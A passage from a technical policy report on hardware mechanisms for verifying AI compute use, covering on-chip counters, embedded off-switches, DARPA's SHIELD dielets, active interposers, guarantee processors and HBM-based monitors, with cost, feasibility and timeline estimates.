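Ageing sensors are better at telling used chips from new ones than at measuring how much a chip has been used, because most of the transistors' slowing happens early. In a common approximation, the slowing is proportional to the sixth root of time, so doubling the hours increases it by only 12%, and a 5% error in measuring it becomes a 34% error in the estimated hours. Temperature and voltage also affect the result, and transistors partly recover when the power is off. A sensor could still reveal that an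 accelerator had been running for two years when its owner claimed it had been in storage.

The same researchers described a more exact alternative, in which a counter adds up clock cycles and stores the total in antifuses. This is close to a simple usage log. It records hours rather than operations, but O'Gara and colleagues include operating hours among the things hardware could verifiably report, and hours are enough to put an upper bound on the size of a training run.

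### Thousands of small security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes circuits that limit use in advance. A chip would contain thousands of security blocks, each responsible for a small but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right.

Every block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to an authoriser, such as a national regulator or a group of treaty members. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its task, and the chip's results become useless. An owner cannot reuse a licence, because the random number will be different next time.

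The blocks have to be small because there are so many of them. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 looks tight, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against physical attacks takes up additional space. If each block were four times as large, the share would be 2%. The area matters less than the work of fitting thousands of blocks into a crowded layout. A fault in any one of them could stop a legitimate customer's chip from working.

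The masks carry the blocks and the public key for checking licences, so the basic design stores no secrets and nobody has to load a key at the factory. This removes the trust problem that affects the H100's device key, but it makes security depend heavily on the authoriser, because anyone who stole its signing key could unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, which would require changing at least one mask for each batch. The random numbers also have to leave the data centre, which may worry owners who keep their machines off the internet. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, though 10,000 blocks with 128-bit numbers would need 160 kilobytes.

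The proposal does not include a usage log. The allowance disappears when the power goes off, and Petrie mentions a tamper-resistant record only as future work. The authoriser would still know the upper limit on what the chips can have done from the licences it has issued.

One variant of the block could be adapted to keep a permanent total of a chip's use. It burns an antifuse bit for each licence instead of using random numbers, so 2,000 bits are enough for daily licences over five years. If a chip burned one bit for every 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a day's work for a busy H100, the same 2,000 bits could record five years of use, and nobody could reduce the total.

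### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari rates feasibility on four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Cloud billing records and power monitoring are rated currently deployable, while on-chip counting and hardware off-switches require research and development. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious view.

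Ansari compares three designs for on-chip counting, and they differ too much to share a single rating. Existing counters are the cheapest but the weakest against a hostile owner. Scattered security blocks provide redundancy, but each is physically exposed because no common barrier surrounds them. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole scheme then depends on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator. Ansari recommends counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and the enclosed processor for treaties.

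A month after Ansari's paper, Pedersen and colleagues showed that the counting already works on thousands of GPUs, but nobody has demonstrated a count that the owner cannot falsify. According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured the security blocks or the guarantee processor, or tested them against physical attack.

Later work on on-chip controls is also at an early stage. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing a GPU down instead of stopping it, for example by reducing the fast memory its processors share. The circuits need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which each store one bit, and cut performance by up to 80%, but they don't log usage. Ma and Forzani tested the design only in a simulator of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, and assumed that no attacker could alter the chip.

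### How long a new die takes to matter

Petrie and Aarne estimate that features built into the die would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, with 1 to 4 years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier.

The second period depends on how fast the industry grows. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all the growth comes from new chips, the old chips make up 15% of the total after 2.7 years and 7% after 3.9. If it doubles every two years, they take 5.4 and 7.8 years to fall to those shares. A slump in data centre spending would therefore delay the spread of a governance feature even if every manufacturer had adopted it.

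Nvidia's recent releases suggest that the lower estimates are too optimistic. The company introduced the H100's generation in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Vera Rubin in 2026. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that Nvidia takes three years to bring a major change from design to release. At that pace, the generation due around 2028 is already well into design, and a request made at the end of 2026 would first affect the one due around 2030. Older chips would then remain useful until sometime between late 2032 and 2034.

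A new product may reuse an existing die. According to the think tank IFP, the H200, released in 2024, has the same processor die as the H100 but more and faster memory. A counting circuit left out of the H100 die would therefore have been absent from the H200 too. IFP also reports that the two chips still power some of the largest AI data centres in the United States.

Ansari arrives at a similar total from CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for deployment. This is weak confirmation, because Aarne contributed to both estimates. If work started at the end of 2026, deployment would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the concentration of chipmaking, which makes it possible to impose such features, could have eroded by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one.

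Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but new circuits on the die will almost certainly take longer. Firmware that signs the readings of existing counters could be ready by then, but it would be only as secure as today's chips.

### Whether outsiders could check the circuit

Features spread throughout a die are hard to remove, but also hard to inspect. To check the security blocks, Petrie suggests that auditors confirm from the chip's layout that all computation passes through several blocks, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph the layers. Nvidia would have to show its complete design to auditors whom a rival government might have chosen. Publishing only the block's design would not be enough, because the rest of the chip could be built to bypass even a perfect block.

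Petrie and Aarne's self-contained block would be much easier to examine, because auditors would need to compare only a small area of the finished chip with the published design. This answers the objection for the block itself. But the block would get its information from the proprietary circuits around it, so even if it counted correctly, its total would be wrong if information about some of the work never reached it.

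Comparing the meter with an independent measurement would limit how much work an owner could conceal. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring power use, which is hard to falsify without physical changes. If the error of about 25% in the V100 experiment also held for large clusters, a power meter would expose an owner who concealed half of the work, but probably not one who concealed a tenth. That would be good enough for a treaty whose limit included a margin for error. The scattered blocks make more sense within one country, where a regulator can require Nvidia to disclose the layout and the main worry is stolen or smuggled chips.

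## Adding a security part during packaging: DARPA's SHIELD and the trusted interposer

A security function can sit on a separate die from the processor. Packaging plants already join dies from different makers, and they could add a small security die from another maker. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried a very simple version of this in a programme called SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense), which aimed to keep counterfeit chips out of military equipment. Like an export official, the Pentagon wanted to trace chips through a long chain of dealers who might lie about them.

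### SHIELD's tag

Military parts pass through many hands. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) mentions a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before final installation. Recycled chips and rejects can enter the supply chain at any of these steps. *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), DARPA's announcement of SHIELD, reports more than a million suspect parts in two years.

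DARPA asked for a "dielet", a die 100 micrometres on each side that would cost less than a cent. A manufacturer could put it into a chip's package or attach it to a finished chip. It would hold a secret key, an encryption engine, and sensors that record interference, such as exposure to light, even when the dielet has no power. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* adds that the dielet should be too fragile to remove from its package intact.

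To check a chip, an inspector holds a reader close to the package. The reader's radio waves power the dielet, and a connected phone sends the dielet's serial number to a central server. The server replies with a challenge. The dielet encrypts its answer with the secret key and returns it with the sensor data.

DARPA gave contracts for this work to Northrop Grumman ($12.3 million), the research institute SRI International ($6.8 million) and Draper Laboratory ($4.1 million), according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015). DARPA reported in September 2015 that the researchers were still using dummy dielets to learn how to cut, sort and place such small objects.

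By July 2018 SRI had a working dielet, 30 micrometres thick, made on TSMC's 28-nanometre process. The factory stored a 256-bit key in each dielet at wafer test and enrolled it with the server. Bernstein and colleagues show one in a small well in the package of a Xilinx chip and say that a complete check took one to two seconds.

The programme seems not to have reached mass production. Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) still referred to prototypes. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, DARPA's Serge Leef puts SHIELD at level 6 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, which means a successful demonstration but not a finished product. Leef was looking for partners to adopt it and suggested uses beyond electronics, such as medicines and rare wines. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, and none of these accounts names a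 product sold with a dielet inside.

Weak demand may have been the obstacle. At the workshop that Rekhi and colleagues summarise, Jeremy Muldavin, who represented an engineering standards committee, said that the market showed very little preference for chips with an assured origin. Price was probably not the obstacle, since Leef put the dielet's cost at under a cent, compared with 25 cents or more for existing security devices. A governance scheme that left the tag optional could meet the same weak demand.

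### What a tag would do for accelerators

At a cent each, 10 million dielets for accelerators would cost only $100,000. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 7 million, or 3 million if the lanes for cutting them apart are 50 micrometres wide, so two to four wafers would be enough. The accelerator's design would not have to change, because the dielet has no electrical connection to the chip it identifies.

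An inspector would have to visit the data centre and hold the reader close to each package, which probably means pulling out server trays and working around the cooling plates. Once the packages were accessible, scanning the sample of 60 accelerators from the earlier example would take a minute or two. The scans would be better evidence than printed serial numbers because the owner could not easily copy a tag or move it to another package.

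SHIELD's use of a shared secret is a drawback between rival states. The server needs a copy of every dielet's key, whereas a verifier of Nvidia's H100 needs only public keys. SRI kept its copies in Amazon's cloud. Because a thief could use them to imitate the dielets, the parties to a treaty would have to agree on somebody to guard them. (Leef describes a dielet that gets its identity from a physically unclonable function instead of a stored key, perhaps because the contractors built different versions. The server would still hold data about each one.)

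The dielet's main limitation is that it has no electrical connection to the accelerator, so a smuggler can destroy it and the accelerator will work exactly as before. This was acceptable for SHIELD because the Pentagon would refuse a part without a valid dielet. A buyer of smuggled accelerators would accept one, so the missing dielet matters only if an inspector later finds the chip. Without an electrical connection, the dielet also can't support firmware attestation or a usage log.

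### Checks in the interposer

A security part must be connected to the processor it controls, preferably where it cannot be bypassed. In *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020), Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues propose putting the security circuits in the interposer, underneath the other dies. (In 2.5D packaging, dies sit side by side on an interposer; in 3D packaging, they are stacked.) The interposer in an accelerator like the H100 is passive, meaning that it contains wiring but no transistors. The proposed interposer is active, with circuits of its own through which all messages between dies must pass.

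Their proposal addresses an old problem in defence procurement. The factories a government trusts usually cannot make the fastest chips. With an active interposer, a system builder could buy fast dies on the open market and have only the interposer made in a trusted factory, on an older process. The design assumes that the purchased dies contain malicious circuits or run malicious software.

The first protection comes from the layout. Each die connects to an interface inside the interposer, and this interface attaches the sender's identity to every request, so a malicious die cannot pose as another. It also cannot read its neighbours' messages, because the interface delivers only those addressed to that die.

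The second protection is a set of monitors, one in front of each memory die, that compare every request with a list of policies. An address policy specifies which processor core may read or write which range of memory. A data policy stops a core from writing a particular value, such as a secret key, to a place where others could read it. The monitor blocks any request that no policy allows. It returns the same error message, after the same delay, whether the address is protected or unused, so that a malicious core can't use the errors to locate protected memory.

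In one simulation, several cores share a calculation and store their intermediate results in the same memory. Core 2 is allowed to use all of a 4-kilobyte block except the four bytes that hold core 1's result. When core 2 tries to overwrite those bytes, the monitor drops the request, so the result survives. The monitor also alerts a small trusted processor in the interposer. This processor manages the policies and can cut off a core that keeps breaking them.

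### What the checks cost

Nabeel and colleagues did not manufacture the system. They simulated 64 small Arm cores on four dies, with four memory dies, and used commercial design tools to produce a full layout. They then compared it with the same layout without the security circuits:

| Measure | Change with the security circuits |
|---|---|
| Delay on the slowest signal path | +1.13% |
| Power | +12.95% |
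| Area taken up by circuits | +9.18% |
| Total length of wiring | +32.79% |
| Area of the dies and interposer | none |

The interposer stayed the same size because the dies that sit on it determine its size, which leaves plenty of room for circuits. However, the added overhead roughly doubled each time the designers doubled the number of policies, starting from 16 of each kind per monitor. The comparison also leaves out the cost of switching from a passive interposer to an active one, because both layouts used an active one.

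*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, covers that switch. It reports that a secured active design used 3.2% less power and 18.5% less silicon in total than an unsecured passive one. The silicon saving came from moving network circuits and voltage regulators from the other dies into the interposer. An accelerator maker might therefore want an active interposer even without the security circuits, which would then be easier to add.

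Williams and colleagues also describe stricter checks on the messages that keep the cores' copies of data consistent. In a 64-core design, these checks slowed ordinary benchmark programs by about 4% on average, and by more when a program often needed data from outside its core's own fast memory. AI training moves data constantly, so the checks may slow an accelerator by more than 4%.

The slowest path in the 2020 design limits the clock to about 100 million cycles a second. At four bytes per cycle, its shared connection would carry about 0.4 gigabytes a second. An H100 exchanges some 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, more than 7,000 times as much. Nobody has shown that an interposer made on an old process could check traffic at that rate.

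The two projects also guard against different threats. Nabeel and colleagues distrust the dies but trust whoever operates the finished system, and they do not consider physical attacks by its user. A regulator may trust Nvidia's dies and worry mainly about the owner, who has physical access to the accelerator and good reason to change the policies. An interposer for governance would therefore need to resist physical tampering and allow only an outside authority to change its policies. It would also need different policies, because rules about memory addresses do not limit the size of a training run.

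### A guarantee processor on its own die

Petrie and Aarne suggest that their guarantee processor could be a separate small die, or chiplet, in the accelerator's package. It could only take measurements, or act as what they call an interlock, a part that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. An interlock could record this traffic, encrypt it so that only approved accelerators can read it, or block it.

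An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. Its designers need to understand the connections but not the proprietary circuits behind them, so Nvidia would have to disclose less, and the same approach could work for Huawei's accelerators. The drawback is speed, because the interlock must keep up with the connection it guards. Petrie and Aarne's rough figures for an H100 show how much depends on which connection that is:

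| Connection | Data per second | Work to encrypt it, as a share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the host computer and wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| To neighbouring GPUs | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| To its own memory | about 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |

These order-of-magnitude estimates assume about 75 operations per byte. Circuits built for encryption might do better, and they can also do much of the work before the data arrives, which keeps the delay short. A simpler interlock could leave encryption to other hardware and only read the data as it passes through a buffer.

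The two outside connections look like the better place for a first interlock. They carry the messages that accelerators exchange during a training run, at about a third of the memory's data rate. They are also less sensitive to delay than the path to the memory, where space next to the processor is scarce. But an interlock on the outside connections could only estimate how many operations the accelerator had performed.

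Repeating part of the work could improve the estimate. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell GPU, which would take about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power. This would make false reports riskier, but it would also push the designer towards a newer manufacturing process. Much of the appeal of a separate die is that a trusted factory could make it on an old one.

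Williams and colleagues object to relying on a separate security die. An untrusted factory might have tampered with it, and another, malicious die might bypass it, since it receives only what the network between the dies delivers. An interlock answers the second objection if there is no route around it. For the first, Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same program on each and comparing the results. With three processors, two that agree could override a faulty or corrupted one. Two rival states could each supply one and ask a neutral country for the third, though every additional part takes up space and gives a saboteur another point to attack.

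### A tag compared with a part on the data path

The main difference between a tag and an interlock is that an accelerator without its tag still works and loses only its proof of identity, while one whose interlock has been torn out loses its connections. The owner would then have to build a replacement that works at full speed. This makes an interlock much more useful against an owner who openly defies the rules, whereas a tag helps mainly against one who still admits inspectors and wants to appear honest.

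The same dependence makes an interlock riskier for honest owners. If one in a thousand parts failed across 10 million accelerators, failed tags would leave inspectors to identify 10,000 accelerators in some other way, while failed interlocks would stop 10,000 accelerators from working or cut their links to the others. Designers would also have to revise the interlock whenever a new generation of accelerators exchanged data faster, whereas the same tag could serve for many years.

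SHIELD showed that a factory can put a key and an encryption engine into a package for very little money. It did not have to solve the hard problems of an interlock, which are speed, reliability and access to the right data. Experience with the tag is therefore of little use in building an interlock, and I would not treat the tag as a cheap first version of one.

### Who could make the part

The main advantage of adding a security part during packaging, rather than building it into the processor die, is that a different manufacturer can make it. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that the Pentagon cannot get a single chip that is both trusted and the most advanced while foreign companies lead in chipmaking. A package can combine an advanced processor die with a simpler security part from a trusted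 factory.

However, the US record with trusted factories is discouraging. The Pentagon began its trusted foundry programme in 2004, and by the National Academies' count the programme supplies only 2% of the department's chips. Its most advanced line makes 12-nanometre chips. Many participating companies receive too few orders to make taking part worthwhile, and in 2020 a senior defence official said the approach had failed. The Pentagon also spent $32.4 million over five and a half years at a small foundry of its own, which produced five batches of wafers in that time.

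A security part for accelerators would avoid the programme's first problem, because Williams and colleagues expect active interposers to use 65- or 90-nanometre processes, which are much older than the 12-nanometre line. Whether it would bring in enough orders depends on the part's size. At 6,000 guarantee dies of 10 square millimetres per wafer, 10 million accelerators would need about 1,700 wafers, a modest one-off order. At 20 large interposers per wafer, a plausible round figure, they would need 500,000 wafers. That is nearly four months of the packaging capacity TSMC expects at the end of 2026, and far more than a small trusted factory could make.

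Nabeel and colleagues point to a compromise in which the builder confines the security circuits to one small region and makes only that region as an active chip, as with Intel's EMIB, which joins neighbouring dies with a small silicon bridge. The trusted factory would then have to supply much less silicon.

### Who installs it

Making the security part in a trusted factory is not enough if the packaging plant can leave it out. Nabeel and colleagues assume that both the interposer and the assembly are trusted, but most accelerators go through TSMC's packaging lines, which install what the accelerator's designer orders. Nvidia might need only a different version of the package, not new masks, to omit a separate die.

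That flexibility could make the feature easier to introduce. Nvidia could fit guarantee processors only in accelerators for export to certain countries, so American customers would not have to pay for them or risk their failure. But smugglers could then seek out accelerators without the part, and a rival state would want proof that its own accelerators were not the only ones with it.

The SHIELD team planned for the chipmaker to send finished chips to a separate SHIELD facility, which would insert the dielets and ship the chips on. This would avoid adding a step to TSMC's crowded lines, and an inspectorate could run the facility. The arrangement works for a tag because a tag can go into a recess in the package or be glued on top. But an interlock or an active interposer has to be installed while the plant is joining the processor to its memory, so it would need TSMC's cooperation and a place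 in TSMC's production schedule.

A security part inside the package is better protected than one on a circuit board, because a thief has to open the package to reach it and would probably ruin the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with circuits at this level would require equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires chips under a microscope.

An auditor could discourage the packaging plant from leaving out security dies by counting the dies delivered and requiring each finished package to respond correctly to a challenge at final test. A stronger method would be to have the processor start only after it has authenticated its security die. But that requires the accelerator's designer to help change the processor, or at least its firmware, and using a separate part was supposed to make the designer's help less necessary.

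## Using the memory stack: proposals for security functions in HBM

A packaging plant could leave out a separate security die, but not the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which every leading accelerator needs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a future version of the base die, at the bottom of each HBM stack, could also monitor the accelerator.

The memory is a good place to look for evidence. A large model does not fit on the processor die, so the processor constantly fetches parts of it from HBM and writes results back. According to Nvidia, HBM mainly holds weights (the numbers a model has learned in training), activations (intermediate results) and, when the model is in use, a cache of the text processed so far. Petrie and Aarne add that HBM is difficult to manufacture, and that it is simpler and varies less between accelerators than many other components. One design might therefore suit several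 companies' chips.

A monitor in the memory would be a poor substitute for a counter on the processor, however. An H100 can perform about 330 operations on 16-bit numbers for every byte it exchanges with its memory. Training can come close to that ratio because it uses each number many times. Generating text for a single user involves only about one operation per byte, because the chip reads each two-byte weight for just one multiplication and one addition. The same memory traffic can therefore accompany anywhere from 3 × 10¹² to nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The memory's contents can show which model the accelerator is working on, but its traffic gives only a rough idea of how much computation the accelerator is doing.

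### Shavit's weight snapshots

The idea of using the memory's contents as evidence comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which designed a scheme for the accelerator's own firmware. In a large training run, each accelerator holds a share of the model's weights and updates it after every training step. The weights at any moment depend on the data, the settings and the random numbers used so far. It would probably be very hard to find a different training run that produced exactly the same weights, so a copy of even one accelerator's share can serve as a fingerprint of the whole run.

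At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the chip's share of the weights to the owner's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand. The firmware either keeps the hash in permanent memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the inspectors trust, in which case the chip stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.

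When inspectors later find a hash, the owner has to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspectors then check whether this training would have produced those weights. They could learn much more from a genuine transcript than from a count of operations. They could see, for example, whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, or what share of the training used reinforcement learning.

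Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a month on a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. At full speed, the run needs about 3,800 accelerators, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,800 will have saved at least one by the end of the month. A chip picked at random then has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, so inspecting 63 chips gives a 90% chance of finding some. Inspecting that many every month comes to about 770 inspections a year. For a run 13 times as large, Shavit's figure falls to 60 a year, because the run uses more of the owner's chips.

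A snapshot taken before a training run passes the legal limit does not show a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. Shavit estimates that, with 10 million accelerators worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

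The snapshots could be more of a burden than the inspections. Copying all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory to the host computer takes about a second. If 100,000 accelerators in one training run each saved a snapshot every ten days, they would pause 10,000 times a day in total. Accelerators in a training run have to wait for one another, so the run could lose nearly three hours a day. Copying only the weights would shorten the pauses. Shavit also recommends taking snapshots as seldom as detection allows, and a run on that many chips would leave evidence even if each chip saved snapshots far less often.

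### Finding the weights and repeating the training

The firmware must be able to locate the weights in memory, and their location differs from program to program. Shavit suggests saving the program with the snapshot, so that inspectors can work out the layout afterwards, or having a trusted server approve each program before it runs. Baker and colleagues propose that the owner declare in advance which memory locations hold the weights and the training data, and that system software check the declaration.

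A harder problem is that the same accelerators also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model and should therefore save snapshots. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme would cover only the chips the owner had agreed to have monitored.

Checking a transcript also means repeating at least part of the training, and different types of GPU round numbers slightly differently, so the repeated run drifts from the original. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a remedy in which the trainer calculates with more digits than necessary, rounds after each intermediate step, and shares the rounding decisions with the auditor. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU, but the larger of the two models tested had only 117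 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has today. The auditor also needs to repeat the work on computers that both sides trust not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call providing such computers "a tall order".

### Moving the monitor into the memory

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware that the processor's manufacturer writes and signs. Shavit acknowledges that a manufacturer working with the processor's owner could include a way to switch off the logging. Placing the monitor in the HBM stack could reduce this risk because a different company would make the stack.

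Petrie and Aarne write that a processor there could take the snapshots and check a random fraction of the accelerator's calculations. Suppose the owner declares that the accelerator is multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices. The full calculation takes about 10¹² operations, but recomputing 100 entries takes only 1.6 million. If 5% of the entries did not match the declaration, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one mismatch. A small, slow processor could do this if it read the inputs before the accelerator overwrote them.

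Such checks are difficult because accelerators normally spread data across all their memory stacks so that they can read from every stack at once. An H100 has five active stacks, so a processor in one stack's base die could directly access only about a fifth of each table, but recomputing an entry takes a complete row and a complete column. The five base dies would have to exchange data, and the only existing route between them runs through the accelerator they are supposed to check.

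HBM also loses its contents when the power goes off, so the base die would need either permanent memory to store the hashes or a device key to sign them before sending them out. The processor could still block a signed message, but it could not forge one, and inspectors would notice if messages stopped arriving.

A simpler option is to read the memory from outside. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read HBM directly, so Petrie and Aarne consider plugging a monitoring card into a free slot in the server. However, the data would pass through several components on the way, and a sophisticated owner might falsify it. Nvidia's confidential computing mode also currently blocks such access. A monitor in the base die would avoid both problems. Even so, Petrie and Aarne chose to start their development plan with the network card, because they consider it the most promising component for outsiders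 to modify. They left open whether moving the monitor into HBM would make it much more secure.

### What the base die can do in 2026

The base die has changed much since Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that HBM had little or no programmable computing ability. SK hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E. For HBM4, now in mass production, it buys them from TSMC, which uses a 12-nanometre-class process, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own foundry on a 4-nanometre process. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* that Micron has confirmed TSMC will make its next base die.

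These processes are used to make processors, so the base die can now hold much more complex circuits. TrendForce reports that customers increasingly ask for HBM with additional logic of their own. Nvidia has gone furthest with NVHBM, which it announced in August 2026. This version of HBM moves the memory controller, the circuit that decides when to read or write which part of the memory, from the processor into the base die. Nvidia plans to use the same technology in its future GPUs and is also offering it to companies that design their own accelerators, the first of which is Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs.

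Moving the memory controller into the base die would make a monitor easier to build. In standard HBM, the controller is on the processor and sets the timing, so a monitor in the base die could read the memory only in gaps between the processor's requests. If the controller were in the same die, the monitor could schedule its own reads among those requests. Every request to a stack would also pass through a single circuit in that stack, and a monitor beside that circuit could record the request or, if the design allowed, block it.

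Processing in memory, where the memory itself does part of the calculation, has made less progress in accelerators. Samsung introduced an HBM version in 2021, but the product it presented in August 2026 is for phones and PCs. In Samsung's test, the newer product cut the time a small language model needed for a task from 12.3 to 5.4 seconds (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 메모리 안에서 AI 연산…LPDDR5X-PIM 성능 공개*). SK hynix is concentrating on packaging instead (Chiang, 2026, *SK Hynix questions PIM as thermal, packaging limits constrain HBM*).

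Heat is one reason for caution, because it becomes harder to remove as stacks grow from 16 layers to 20 or more. 권 (2026) explains in *삼성전자 '생각하는 메모리' vs SK하이닉스 '식히는 HBM'* that SK hynix has developed a cooling element for the area where heat collects, next to the circuits that exchange data with the processor. A monitor that had to inspect all the traffic would belong in the same area.

Nvidia mentions no security processor in its descriptions of NVHBM, and the prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use from outside, not from within the memory. Samsung's products show that memory can perform calculations, but not that a monitor inside an HBM stack could recognise a model's weights, keep up with a leading accelerator, or withstand an owner determined to disable it. The next generation, HBM4E, is already at the sampling stage and due in 2027, according to TechRadar's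 *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*, so a security circuit requested now would probably have to wait for a later generation.

### How much encryption would cost

A monitor that only takes snapshots and makes spot checks adds little work. Encrypting everything that passes between the processor and its memory would add far more, about 11% of an H100's computing power by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. They count 75 operations per byte for AES-256, a standard cipher. Encryption takes 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte, and verifying that nobody has altered the data adds about 25.

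At 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, the memory traffic would take 2.25 × 10¹⁴ operations, out of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ that the chip can perform each second on 8-bit integers. The same calculation gives 3% for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, and 0.5% for PCIe, the connection to the host computer and the wider network. (The sum printed in the paper for PCIe uses the memory's data rate by mistake instead of 128 gigabytes a second, but the result is correct.)

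These percentages measure the extra circuitry encryption would need, not any slowdown of the accelerator. Most of an H100's integer operations run in matrix units, which cannot run a cipher efficiently, so a designer would add dedicated circuits. Both ends of the connection would need them, and one end is on the processor die.

Which connections need encryption depends on what the owner can reach. If only the processor die is protected, all three need it, for a total of about 15%. If the whole package is protected, memory traffic stays inside the protected area and the total falls to about 4%. A barrier around a full rack would also enclose the NVLink connections, leaving only the third connection to encrypt, at 0.5%.

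Researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from servers through the exposed connections of memory modules that plug into the circuit board. HBM's connections instead run through the interposer, inside the package, so a scheme that relies on tamper-evident packages could reasonably leave HBM traffic unencrypted.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a less demanding method for network traffic, in which the devices authenticate only some blocks of data and keep secret which ones. It would not keep the data itself secret. If a memory monitor checked one block in 100, the 11% would shrink to about 0.1%. An attacker who altered a single block would escape detection 99% of the time, but one who altered 500 would escape less than 1% of the time.

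### Three memory makers or one chip designer

A security function built into the memory might not require Nvidia's cooperation. If SK hynix, Samsung and Micron all agreed to include it, no accelerator designer outside China could easily buy HBM without it, and the same function would reach the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

In practice, a security function in the memory also needs support from the processor. The industry body JEDEC specifies the connection for standard HBM so that any maker's memory works with any designer's processor. HBM4 already has one such function, a defence against row hammer, in which rapid repeated access to one row of memory corrupts its neighbours. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* calls this defence directed refresh management. The memory refreshes the threatened rows when the processor's memory controller sends the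 command. A function that took snapshots on command would similarly need support on both sides. Memory makers and chip designers agreed on the row hammer defence because it protects their customers, whereas a monitor would restrict those customers.

Custom memory shifts the decision further towards the chip designer. According to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), Nvidia designs the NVHBM controller, interface and link, and the three memory makers build the base die to order. 박 (2026) writes in *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'* that Nvidia has reportedly asked all three to have the die made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. If so, the processor and the base die would share a designer and a foundry, and the memory would lose much of its appeal as an independent place for a monitor. AMD and Broadcom may make similar demands. Kim Joung-ho of the Korean research university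 KAIST says that the work of designing memory differs between Nvidia, AMD and Google. This weakens Petrie and Aarne's argument that one monitor could serve many accelerators.

For accelerators with NVHBM, a regulator would therefore have to persuade Nvidia before requiring the three memory makers to follow its design, so working through the memory makers is no easier than persuading Nvidia. Building the feature into NVHBM has one advantage over a circuit on Nvidia's own processors, because it would also reach accelerators that other companies design around NVHBM. However, Amazon might object to a rival's monitor having access to its models, and would presumably want to inspect the design. Companies could also avoid the feature altogether by working with Broadcom, which Counterpoint describes as the only large design house without ties to Nvidia's platform.

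The memory makers still have some influence. Yoon Ji-won, also of KAIST, told 박 that they hold most of the initiative for now, while chip designers make requests. Yoon advises memory makers to agree with each customer on which areas of the base die each will design. A monitor independent of Nvidia would have to be in the memory maker's area, and Nvidia would still have to agree to connect its controller to the monitor.

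## Security chips added at board assembly: Titan, Cerberus and Cisco's trust anchor

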